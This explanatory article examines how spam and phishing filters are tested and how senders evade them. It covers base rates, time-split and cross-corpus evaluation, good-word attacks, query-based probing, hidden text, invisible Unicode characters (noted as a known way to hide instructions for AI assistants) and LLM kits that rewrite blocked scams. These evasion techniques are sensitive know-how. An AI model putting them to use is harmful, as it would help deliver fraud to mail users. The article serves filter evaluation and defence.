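|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

A filter with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one legitimate message in 9,900, to have 99% precision when 1% of mail is phishing.

Many papers report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 also depends on the base rate, π. A program that flags every message has perfect recall and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). On a test set that is half phishing, this comes to 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 there is only slightly better than flagging everything.

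### Testing on later mail

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how security researchers test learned detectors. It checked 30 papers from leading conferences of the previous ten years for ten pitfalls, and every paper had at least three. One pitfall was sampling bias, which arises because public data are scarce and researchers make do with synthetic data or combine several sources. Another was label inaccuracy, which occurs when the labels treated as correct are wrong or change over time.

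One recommendation is to keep messages with uncertain labels in the test data, because dropping them leaves messages that are easier to classify than live mail. Later projects took up some of the recommendations, and the most widely useful one is about time.

The usual way to test a filter is to shuffle the collection, train on 70% of it and test on the rest. Shuffling puts copies of the same campaign on both sides and lets a filter train on December's mail before it classifies mail from January of the same year. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping, and found that it had inflated results in malware detection. A fairer test trains on January to June and tests on July, then moves everything forward a month and repeats. The filter also has to compute everything else it learns from data, such as a weight for how common each word is, from the training months alone. Researchers often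 compute these weights from the whole collection by mistake.

Testers can use the same mail to measure how quickly a filter goes out of date. They train it once on mail from January to June, then test it separately on July, August and September to see how fast the errors rise.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much phishing has changed. It uses 3.8 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, obtained through the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition whose members report suspicious mail. Removing duplicates and incomplete messages left 2.9 million. A language model, GPT-5.1, labelled each email's theme, whom it impersonated and what it asked the reader to do. On 1,000 emails that two researchers labelled by hand, the model's F1 was at least 0.98 for each type of label. Those scores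 may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept only the labels they agreed on.

To look further back, they linked their data to Nazario's corpus for 2015 to 2025. In 2015, 6.7% of phishing emails about invoices asked the reader to make contact offline, typically by phone. In 2025, 46.9% did, and offline contact had replaced following a link as the most common request. A filter trained on the older invoice emails would have learned to look for a suspicious link, which many of the newer ones don't need.

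Emails about a supposed problem with the reader's account still mostly ask for a click, but their vocabulary has moved from words like "mailbox" to "cloud", "files" and "storage". That change would show up in a filter's word counts even though the trick is the same.

Some of the rise in offline contact may come from differences between the collections, since a researcher's personal archive and reports from APWG members cover different victims. But the increase is sevenfold, and the contents of the emails also suggest a real rise. About 139,000 of the recent emails carried a PDF, and nearly two thirds of all the PDFs were invoices that impersonated a private company and asked for offline contact. The messages carrying them were much shorter than usual, so a filter that uses only the message text has few words to count.

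Overall error rates could easily hide this. Across all themes, 73% of the recent emails still asked the reader to follow a link, so the overall error rate might look fairly steady even if the filter missed most invoice phishing. The auditor should break down the results by theme as well as by month.

### Testing on somebody else's mail

Training a filter on a company's older mail and testing it on the newer mail won't reveal whether the filter has learned patterns specific to that company. To check for this, the auditor needs a corpus from another source.

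Pajola and colleagues trained six kinds of detector on each of eight datasets and tested every detector on all eight, repeating each experiment five times. Most detectors had an F1 above 0.9 on mail from the dataset they were trained on, but did much worse on the other datasets. After training on the CEAS corpus, logistic regression, which adds up weighted word counts, scored 0.98 on that corpus and 0.27 on a version of Ling-Spam, whose ham comes from a linguistics mailing list.

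The scores look even worse compared with flagging every message, which would score 0.28 on that version of Ling-Spam, where only 16% of the mail is spam. Detectors trained on the 2024 Chataut dataset, which is 80% phishing, seem to have flagged nearly every message. One of them, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees), scored 1.00 on Chataut's own mail. On CEAS, SpamAssassin and Ling-Spam it scored 0.72, 0.45 and 0.28, almost the same as a program that called every message phishing would have scored (0.72, 0.45 and 0.27).

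Training on several sources helps. When Pajola and colleagues trained on seven datasets and tested on the eighth, a small neural network scored at least 0.89 every time. The eight datasets included two versions each of Enron and Ling-Spam, which made the test easier because leaving out one version still left the other in the training sample. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan left out one of six separate corpora at a time, and their logistic regression scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

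That can be consistent with Arp and colleagues' advice against mixing data from incompatible sources, though the two seem to conflict. Mixing is most dangerous when one source supplies the ham and another the spam, because the filter can then succeed by recognising sources. If every source supplies plenty of both, recognising the source doesn't help much, so the filter is more likely to learn what spam messages have in common. An auditor can check this before training by counting the spam and ham from each source.

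Pajola and colleagues also built a new test set, because no combination of old corpora contains recent phishing. They had GPT-4o-mini invent 360 companies in four countries, five employees for each company, and ten emails for each employee, half of them phishing. Discarding faulty output left 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German.

Toth and colleagues tested the older detectors on the English part. No detector trained on a single dataset had an F1 above 0.73, and training on all eight together raised the best score only to about 0.75. Flagging every message would have scored 0.69. They summarise this as a fall in accuracy of up to 40 percentage points. Of the fourteen language models tested with no special training for the task, twelve scored at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 0.95.

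In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on examples of the task, gives the best of both. They trained two versions of each of three small open models, one only on Enron mail and the other on a mixture of Enron, SpamAssassin and a newer phishing corpus.

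| Model | Trained and tested on Enron (F1) | Trained and tested on the mixture (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The researchers conclude that Gemma benefits from varied training data and that Llama can't combine it. The table doesn't quite establish that, because the test messages change along with the training data. Comparing both versions of Llama on the same messages would isolate the effect of training.

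The paper describes the newer corpus as containing only phishing, yet reports a precision of 53% for the untrained Llama on it. If the corpus had no legitimate mail, every message the model flagged would be phishing, and precision would be 100%. The corpus probably did contain legitimate mail, in which case the description of the training mixture is wrong.

A bigger model may not solve the problem. Pajola and colleagues' logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.96 on Enron mail after training on it, well above all three fine-tuned models. The two papers used different versions of the corpus and may have averaged F1 differently, but the gap is wide.

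### Setting the base rate and removing near-copies

Test sets are often about half spam because balanced sets are convenient. An auditor can calculate precision at a realistic base rate without collecting a new set. They measure recall on the spam and the false-positive rate on the ham, then put both into the formula for precision with the live base rate.

The live base rate may be unknown, but the filter's own output gives an estimate. If the filter flags a share q of live mail, then q = π·r + (1 − π)·f, and so

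π = (q − f) / (r − f).

If a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 2% of live mail, the base rate of spam is probably about 1%. This estimate assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in live mail as in the test. It can be badly off if the messages themselves have also changed.

Arp and colleagues show that the ROC curve, a popular graph, can hide the problem. It plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and neither quantity depends on the base rate. In their example, with one attack for every hundred harmless cases, a detector's curve looks excellent but its precision is too low for practical use.

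The proportion of phishing in the training sample also matters. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that detectors trained on mostly phishing kept a high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall dropped sharply when they could raise only a limited number of alerts, as a security team with little time would require. Detectors trained on little phishing missed a lot of it when it became common.

*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that takes several of these precautions. It contains web pages rather than emails, but the problems are the same. The researchers collected phishing pages from July 2024 to December 2025, loading each in a real browser within minutes of a report, before its host could take it down. The harmless pages came mainly from the anonymised browsing of more than six million users of a security product, with some from searches for brands that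 phishers often imitate. These pages are closer to what people visit than a general crawl of the web would be.

The researchers split the data by time and offer test sets with five base rates, from 0.05% to 5%. At 0.05%, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 5%. The test sets still aren't fully representative, because the researchers selected for difficulty and variety.

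They also dropped test pages that were too similar to any training page. Phishers often build sites from ready-made kits, so pages at different addresses can be nearly identical, and comparing addresses won't find them. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so the program first uses a hashing method that tends to group similar pages together. Spam campaigns built from a template produce the same kind of near-duplicates in mail.

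Suppose 40% of the test messages are near-copies of training messages and the filter gets all of those right, but it errs on 10% of the others. Its measured error is 6%, which is a poor guide to how it will handle the next campaign. But live mail also contains copies of last week's spam, and stopping them should count in the filter's results. With a time split, it makes sense to report both the 6% error for the whole month and the 10% error for messages unlike anything in the training sample.

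### Testing on a live stream

Even a careful test on stored mail lacks some of the information a filter would have had when the mail arrived. A stored message doesn't record what other servers were receiving at the time, and its links may have since gone dead. Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, avoids these problems by sending each message to all the products at the same time, as it comes in.

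Current commercial products do very well in these tests. In the public September 2026 round, nine of the ten full products earned certification, and Bitdefender's caught 99.994% of the spam and 99.97% of the phishing with no false positives (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*).

*VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026*, by Răileanu and Luca, describes the previous round, which ran for 16 days in May. Nine of the ten full products caught at least 99.3% of the spam and blocked no legitimate messages. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate messages.

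The stream consisted of 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate ones and 53 newsletters. With no false positives among 1,177 legitimate messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a week would lose 25 of them.

A filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, also depends on how much of the mail is spam. In that stream, Rspamd's precision was over 99.9% because there was so little ham to flag. With the same error rates, it would be about 95% if half the mail were spam, and 17% if only 1% were.

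About 79% of the spam came from one supplier, Project Honey Pot. Rspamd caught 71% of that spam but only 48% of the spam from the smallest supplier, so a different mix of suppliers would have changed its overall score considerably. A different mix would hardly have changed the scores of the leading products, which caught more than 99.9% of the spam from every supplier.

Live streams also differ from one another. The share of spam that came from US addresses was 41% in the June report and 68% in the September report. The three phishing emails that the September report describes in detail were in Dutch, German and Romanian, so an English corpus would have contained nothing like them.

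Half of the products that Virus Bulletin tested took part privately and their results are unpublished, so the published scores may well be better than average.

Another test shows how a filter's position changes the mail it receives. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) evaluates products that work behind Microsoft 365's own filter. In August 2026, Microsoft's filter let through 131 of 93,734 spam messages and four of 9,725 phishing emails. The testers warn against drawing conclusions about Microsoft's product from these figures, because they depend on one configuration and one mix of mail. About 71% of the spam came from Project Honey Pot.

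The two add-ons in the public test stopped 96% and 94% of the spam that Microsoft's filter had missed. Such an add-on needs training on the spam that the first filter misses, which is rarer than ordinary spam and probably harder to recognise. Even a carefully collected sample of all incoming spam would be unrepresentative for this purpose.

### Are the new test sets any better?

A reader could object that if Enron's emails are a poor stand-in for a company's mail, there is no clear reason to trust emails that a language model made up or that volunteers happened to report.

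The objection is strongest against synthetic mail. In Pajola and colleagues' dataset, a language model wrote both the phishing and the ham, with different instructions for each. Language models may do well on this dataset partly because they recognise the kind of email a language model writes when asked for phishing. The older detectors may do badly partly because the generated ham looks nothing like real office mail.

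In a survey, 30 people rated how convincing the phishing emails were from 1 to 5. The synthetic emails averaged 3.4, against 2.7 for Nazario's and about 1.5 for those from Enron and SpamAssassin. This is some evidence that the synthetic phishing is realistic, but nobody rated the ham, and a convincing email can still be uncommon. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), which presents a newer synthetic workplace set from Sandia, acknowledges that the set is no substitute for real organisational mail.

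Starting from real messages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Toth and colleagues rewrote real emails, 300 of which came from volunteers' private and work inboxes. When given only the subject and text, one of their two models, Qwen 2.5, was clearly less accurate on the private originals than on messages from public corpora. Gemini did about equally well on both. Public mail was therefore a misleading guide to Qwen's accuracy on private mail but not to Gemini's, and only testing on the private messages could show the difference.

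Collections of reported mail underrepresent the most convincing phishing, because people report a message only if it gets past any earlier filters and they then find it suspicious. People who report mail also make mistakes about which messages are phishing, though Park and colleagues used reports that APWG had reviewed.

These sets are still useful, though their faults limit what a company can learn from them. If a filter misses invented invoices that ask for a phone call, and people are reporting real ones by the thousand, the filter has a weakness worth fixing. To estimate the percentage it will miss in live mail, the company needs a random sample of its own mail, not the invented set.

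Such a sample is unbiased, but it contains little spam because spam is rare among the messages a good filter lets through. Suppose the company receives 100,000 messages in a week and the filter flags 2,000. Someone reads 500 of the flagged messages, chosen at random, and 450 turn out to be spam, so the filter caught about 1,800. Someone then reads 1,000 of the other 98,000 and finds one spam message. The best guess is that the filter missed 98, which gives a recall of 95%. But one find in a thousand is compatible with anything from 2 to about 545 missed messages, so the recall could be anywhere from 77% to almost 100%.

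Reading 10,000 of the unflagged messages and finding ten would narrow the range to between 91% and 97%. That takes several days and means reading colleagues' private mail, so few companies will do it every week. A reasonable compromise is to use honeypot and synthetic messages often, to catch sudden failures, and to read a large random sample a few times a year.

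## How senders make live spam unlike the spam in the training sample

Some changes in live mail are accidental, but spammers make others to fool the filter. This evasion leaves the training sample unchanged but makes new spam so different that the old spam no longer represents it. Spammers can remove features typical of past spam or add features typical of past ham. Adding words typical of ham is called a good-word attack.

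### How five words can outweigh a sales pitch

A naive Bayes filter adds up evidence from separate words. Each word contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ham. The sum, plus a term for the base rate, is the message's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the message is spam.

Suppose a message scores +6. The odds that it is spam are then e⁶ to 1, or about 403 to 1, which makes p about 99.75%. The sender adds five words that are each four times as common in ham as in spam. Each adds ln(1/4), or about −1.39, to the score. Together they lower it by 6.93 to −0.93, and p falls to 28%. A filter that blocks everything above 50% now delivers the message, although the sales pitch hasn't changed. If the filter blocks only messages above 90%, three of these words are enough to get the message delivered.

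| Step | Result | What the filter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original message | +6 | The training labels are true, and live spam uses each word as often as the training spam did |
| Count the added words | Five more words | The text the filter parses is the text the reader sees |
| Look up each added word | −1.39 | The word is still four times as common in ham as in spam |
| Add up the five contributions | −6.93 | Each word is independent evidence |

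The words a sender adds become more common in live spam than they were in the training spam, so the filter's assumption about their frequency is false. Suppose one of these words occurs in 8% of ham and 2% of the training spam. If this sender produces half of all live spam and puts the word in every message, it occurs in 51% of live spam. The word is then about six times as common in spam as in ham, so a filter with current figures would count it as +1.85, while the old filter still counts it as −1.39.

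The filter's independence assumption multiplies the error. The sender pastes in the five words as a block, so they are one piece of evidence, but the filter counts them as five.

Removing evidence of spam works the same way. If three words in the original message are each eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, each adds 2.08 to the score. A sender who disguises all three so that the filter doesn't recognise them lowers the score from +6 to −0.24, which is a 44% probability of spam.

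Getting spam past SpamBayes takes more padding because the filter has an "unsure" range. The earlier example message, with three tokens scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, had a final score of 0.98. A word four times as common in ham as in spam has a token score of 0.2. Adding five such words lowers the message's score to 0.47, which is "unsure". Adding ten lowers it to 0.149, just under the default threshold for ham. A spam message with more than three telltale tokens would need more padding.

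An auditor can measure a real filter's vulnerability to added words by taking a few hundred spam messages it catches, adding common business words one at a time, and recording how many each message needs to get through.

### How a sender finds the right words

The sender in the example knew how common each word was in the victim's mail, but real senders have to guess or experiment. At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free filter POPFile, demonstrated a way to experiment. He sent a filter thousands of copies of one spam message, each with different random words added, and trained a second filter on the record of which copies had got through. The second filter then identified the words that helped the message most in getting through. The method works only if the sender can find out which copies arrived.

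Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game. As Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, the designer first builds the best filter for unaltered mail. The spammer then works out the best attack on that filter, the designer builds the best filter against that attack, and so on. The calculation assumes that each side knows all of the other's parameters, which is unrealistic when both have reasons to hide them.

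Ríos Insua and colleagues also tested the smallest possible good-word attack, which adds a single word to each spam message. The share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. That figure varied widely across repeated tests on different splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The test collection, Spambase, describes each message by the frequencies of only 48 words and a few other features, so one word affects the result far more than it would in a filter that uses 50,000 tokens.

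Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who can only test whether a given message gets through. They studied linear filters, which add up a fixed weight for each word, as naive Bayes does. The spammer starts with a spam message and a harmless one that passes, and lists the changes that would turn the first into the second. The spammer then drops any change the spam can pass without, and replaces two changes with a new one whenever the message still passes.

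When neither step works any more, no other available change can replace two that the spammer has already made. The spammer's disguise therefore uses fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can always get this close to the minimum with a number of queries polynomial in the number of words.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. With ten changes left and 1,000 candidate words, trying each word as a replacement for each pair of changes would take 45,000 queries. Lowd and Meek tested their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They considered the number of queries reasonable and suggested running them in parallel. The filters used more than 250,000 features, but an attacker with a much shorter list of English words did almost as well, so keeping a filter's vocabulary secret gives little protection.

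Another paper by the same pair tested good-word attacks directly. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarizes the test, reporting that a fairly small number of easily identified words got about half of the blocked spam through. It also reports that other researchers, studying SpamBayes, found that such attacks often work only against particular filters.

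### Text that the reader never sees

Senders often hide the harmless words they add to spam, because a paragraph of office vocabulary under an advertisement for pills looks odd. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes a case from Gmail a few years earlier. A spammer noticed that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one, so the spammer added an invisible first part listing many reputable web domains, which a filter might count as evidence of ham. Bursztein presents this as an attempt to evade detection and doesn't report how often it worked.

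Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a good independent count of such tricks in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*. They compared the source code of 386 phishing emails, which French users had reported in 2024, with what a mail program displays.

| Technique | Share of the 386 emails |
|---|---|
| Main message inside an image | 47.0% |
| Plain-text version different from the formatted version | 21.0% |
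| Invisible passages of meaningful text, such as news or Wikipedia articles | 15.3% |
| Long invisible strings of random characters | 15.1% |
| Words broken up by formatting code | 4.2% |

With a sample of this size, a share near 15% has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. The sample may also overstate how common the tricks are, because some of these reported emails had probably gotten past a filter.

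Dalmiere and colleagues also checked how each technique related to the score that SpamAssassin, a free filter, gave the message. Emails with their text in an image tended to get lower spam scores, while those with badly formed web code tended to get higher ones. Some disguises may therefore make spam easier to catch. The researchers didn't test the same message with and without the disguise, so they found only a correlation.

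They point out that people who prepare public phishing collections often discard messages with corrupted or unusual structure. This makes the data easier to use but removes heavily disguised mail from the training sample. A filter trained on what remains is poorly prepared for evasion from the start.

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes a rise in hidden, irrelevant text during monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that used hidden text since April, all in one campaign that offered gift cards and expiring rewards. The emails contained invisible stories and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The senders used several hiding methods at once, so that the text would stay hidden if one failed.

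Barracuda counted attacks it had detected, so the million measures how common the technique is, not how well it works. The company also says that hidden text can mislead filters based on language models, because these filters often process the source code without distinguishing the parts the reader can see. The mechanism is plausible, but Barracuda sells email security and publishes no test of how often filters are misled this way.

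Hidden text can also break up words. An appendix to the study by Park and colleagues describes an email with a button that appeared to read "Download SSA Document", a reference to the US Social Security Administration. In the source code, the invisible number 33191 stood between the visible characters. The appendix gives only this example and no estimate of how common the trick is.

To analyse what recipients saw, Park and colleagues removed text that the source code hid in either of two standard ways. This cleaning would probably miss text hidden in other ways, including some of those used in Barracuda's campaign. A more reliable check is to render the message as an image, extract the visible words and compare them with the words the filter parsed.

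### An invisible character becomes a clue

Senders can break up a word with a single invisible character. Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that did this on a very large scale, using characters that most programs don't display. They come from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Security researchers had made these characters well known as a way to hide instructions for AI assistants, and Microsoft found the campaign while searching for such instructions.

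The campaign's senders offered business loans and put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Readers saw the normal word, but a filter might split it into "fun" and "ding" or treat it as an unknown token. SpamBayes ignores unknown tokens, so it would lose the evidence from "funding" and might even count "fun" as a sign of ham.

Microsoft's search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volume peaked at 2.37 million, then declined, and fell sharply after 15 May. The broader campaign started before the senders adopted the technique and continued after they dropped it, so a filter trained to recognise only the characters would have missed the earlier and later messages.

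The invisible characters also made the messages easier to detect, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains them. The main exception is the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which caused false alarms in the first version of the search. A filter can recover the word "funding" by deleting the invisible characters before it splits a message into words. If it also records that they were there, it can use their presence as a strong new sign of spam.

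Microsoft reports that its filter flagged over 99% of the messages using layers that did not depend on the characters, such as checks on the sender, network address and links. This is the company's figure for its own product. One percent of the busiest day's volume would still be about 23,700 messages. The 99% figure doesn't show whether the trick would have fooled a filter that relies on words alone.

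### Attacks on deep-learning filters

Newer filters use neural networks, which can take word order and context into account. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six of them and attacked each in several ways. They used one of the filters, an LSTM, to score individual words by how spam-like they were, then altered the words with the most extreme scores. The table gives each filter's accuracy, in percent, on Enron mail, except in the last column, which is for emails written by a language model.

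| Filter | No attack | Words blanked out | Letters inserted | Synonyms | One ham sentence added to spam | AI-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which reads words in order | 98.6 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention, which weights the words | 99.1 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 39.8 |
| CNN, which looks for short patterns | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 97.1 | 59.3 | 39.5 |
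| Dense network, with fully connected layers | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 32.2 |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model | 97.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 |

Replacing words with a marker for an unknown word did the most damage to the LSTM and DistilBERT. Both fell to 55.4% accuracy, only slightly better than the roughly 52% from giving every message the same verdict. The scores used to choose the words came from the LSTM, so its drop is unsurprising. DistilBERT fell just as far, which suggests that a sender could choose words by experimenting on one filter and use them against another.

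The choice of words mattered a great deal. When the researchers blanked out words they had picked using attention weights, which measure how much a network relies on each word, all six filters were between 84% and 92% accurate.

A spammer can't blank out the words that make the offer, because the message would no longer sell anything. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the meaning, but it lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the researchers changed few of them. If the spammer instead inserts an invisible character into a word, the reader still sees the original word, but a filter that doesn't remove the character may treat the word as unknown. The results for blanked-out words therefore suggest how vulnerable such a filter could be.

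Most of the networks performed well with one added ham sentence. The CNN's 59.3% is probably a mistake, because its errors are in the opposite class from those of the other five. The Barracuda campaign hid whole stories in its emails, so a test with one sentence is weak evidence of how the same networks would perform with that much padding.

The AI-written mail consisted of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages generated by GPT-3.5. This was closer to a test on mail from a different source than to an attack, as Hotoğlu and colleagues call it, because nobody altered the messages to get past a particular filter and half of them were legitimate. Five filters were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They had probably learned features that distinguished spam from legitimate mail in the Enron data but indicated the opposite in the new messages.

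### Kits that rewrite blocked messages

Criminals can now buy tools that combine querying with rewriting. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that the security company Varonis warned about. The kit tests a scam email against spam filters, has a language model rewrite it if it is blocked, and repeats this until the email passes. It also removes patterns typical of machine-written text.

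This is similar to Graham-Cumming's experiment, except that a language model can reword the message without changing the offer. Abnormal AI, another security company, describes a kit called InboxPrime AI that checks a draft for problematic words, excessive formatting code and suspicious links, then suggests corrections.

These reports are good evidence that such tools are for sale but weak evidence that the tools work, because the reports list features and give no measured delivery rates. A message that passes a test filter may still be blocked by the victim's filter, which may check the sender as well as the text.

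There is some evidence that spammers reword their messages in real attacks. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents. Huntress' report suggests that attackers used generative AI to vary them, though simpler software can also produce variants. This variation defeats a filter that looks for exact copies of known spam, but it does less harm to a filter that counts words if the variants still share a vocabulary.

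### What limits the sender

A disguised message still has to persuade its reader. Most senders in Park and colleagues' data want the reader to click, so they have to include a working link however much they vary the story, and a filter can examine that link.

Language models have made it easier to write persuasive messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 participants, in which 54% of those sent personalised phishing emails produced by AI without human help clicked a link. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for control emails. Each group had only roughly 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be from about 34% to 74%. The same paper reports that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. A filter may therefore still be able to recognise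 AI-written phishing, even if it persuades people as well as an expert's does.

Queries and tools cost money. In the earlier example, a new wording earned a spammer an extra $80 for every million messages. At that rate, the spammer would need 75 mailings of a million messages each to recover the price of TheMailer. A criminal who steals company passwords may recover it with one successful theft.

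Bursztein recommends making it harder for attackers to experiment by giving them little feedback, delaying it, and limiting how often one account or network address can send test messages. Attackers respond by creating fake accounts and using hijacked computers. A black market now also sells accounts and addresses, so the cost of each batch of test messages includes the price of a new account.

Senders usually find it harder to replace their sending infrastructure than their wording. The loan campaign used about 150 domains on its first day, with names that combined words from a small set such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". In the two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the campaign's mail came from one block of network addresses.

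Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) gives a larger example. In early March 2026, the company's Digital Crimes Unit began disrupting the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a phishing service. Phishing linked to the service fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. The effect wasn't immediate, as the steepest monthly fall came in May. Microsoft was measuring the success of its own operation, and some of Tycoon2FA's customers may have moved to other services.

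Senders can also use services that have a good reputation. The loan campaign came from a range of addresses belonging to ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, so blocking that range would also have stopped ordinary newsletters. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that the invisible characters do not change its moderation system's results. The campaign still sent millions of messages through the platform, so detecting spam despite this one disguise was not enough to stop it.

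The attackers Barracuda described used hijacked websites and lookalike domains, and set them up to pass a standard check that a message really comes from the domain it names. The check doesn't show whether the domain's owner is honest. In their September test, Răileanu and Luca also saw phishing from authenticated or plausible senders, with links to pages that could look harmless to an automated scanner.

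The imaginary company with one SpamBayes filter has much less protection than Microsoft's customers. SpamBayes counts some header tokens, but it has no shared record of recent abuse by senders and websites, so Microsoft's 99% is a poor guide to how much spam the company would catch.

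## Checking whether the labels are true

The second row of the imaginary company's table depends on every training label being true, but many labels come from people who weren't trying to classify the message. Someone who clicks "report spam" usually just wants a message to go away, but the filter's operator treats the click as a statement that the message is spam.

### What counts as spam

Whether a label is true depends on the definition of spam, and definitions differ. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) explain in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the organisers of the TREC test collections counted a message as spam only if it was unsolicited, unwanted, sent indiscriminately, and from a sender with no current relationship with the recipient. Google used a much wider definition. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007) define spam in *The War Against Spam*, an account of the company's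 defences, as anything the user doesn't want. A shop's weekly offer to an existing customer is therefore ham under TREC's definition, but it is spam under Google's if the customer doesn't want it.

People often report mail that may not be spam. In a survey of 2,035 web users covered by MediaPost's *Return Path*, 36% said they press the spam button to get off lists they had agreed to join. According to Daily Research News Online's *Survey Reveals Spam Misconceptions* (2008), 56% of people surveyed sometimes report mail from senders they know or mail that doesn't interest them. Marketing companies ran both surveys and have an interest in calling such mail legitimate. But Fastmail, a mail provider, describes the same habits in *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* and suspects that some customers use the button to delete messages.

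Researchers call mail that reasonable people label differently *gray mail*. If 60% of recipients want a newsletter and 40% don't, a filter that treats every copy the same way is wrong for at least 40% of them. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) also found, using a large collection of real mail, that even an optimal filter does badly on gray mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. An auditor can find gray mail by looking for campaigns whose copies carry different labels. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) compared four methods and found this one the most reliable.

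Some companies have added a third class for marketing mail. Cisco Talos' *Email Submission* treats this mail as legitimate but sometimes unwanted, and Microsoft (2026) is adding a Promotions folder to Outlook. An auditor can give labellers the same option, so that a disagreement about a newsletter isn't mistaken for an error about fraud.

### When nobody reports a message

Users label only the filter's mistakes, and Taylor and colleagues point out that many users rarely or never report those. The operator therefore has to decide how to label an unreported message.

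Suppose 10,000 copies of a new spam campaign reach inboxes and 3,000 recipients report it. If unreported copies count as ham, the training sample gains 3,000 copies labeled "spam" and 7,000 labeled "ham". The filter then estimates that such a message has a 30% chance of being spam, and it delivers the next batch. In SpamBayes, if the sample has equal numbers of spam and ham labels, a token that occurs only in this campaign scores 0.3, which counts as evidence of ham. A message with ten such tokens and no other evidence scores 0.12, which is below the default threshold for ham.

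More generally, let v be the share of recipients who consider a message spam and r the share of them who report it. If nobody else reports it, the share of spam labels is r·v. When r is below one half, even mail that everyone considers spam gets mostly ham labels. Such low rates are plausible, since MarketingProfs describes a 2010 survey in six countries in which 39% of email users said they press the spam button on suspect mail and 47% said they delete it without flagging it.

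Throwing away the unreported copies causes the opposite error. If 50 of a newsletter's 10,000 subscribers report it and the operator keeps only those 50 labels, the newsletter looks like pure spam. Dividing the reported share by r gives a better estimate of v. The operator can measure r by asking a random sample of recipients what they think of their mail. If r is 30%, the spam campaign's 3,000 reports imply that all its recipients consider it spam, while the newsletter's 50 reports imply that fewer than 2% do. The estimate will be off if people report some kinds of mail more readily than others.

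Taylor and colleagues say the spam folder is a worse problem because many users rarely look there for legitimate mail. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 200 copies of a supplier's invoice and ten people rescue theirs. If the operator counts the other 190 as spam, 95% of the copies have a false label, and the next filter trained on them will block the invoice with more confidence.

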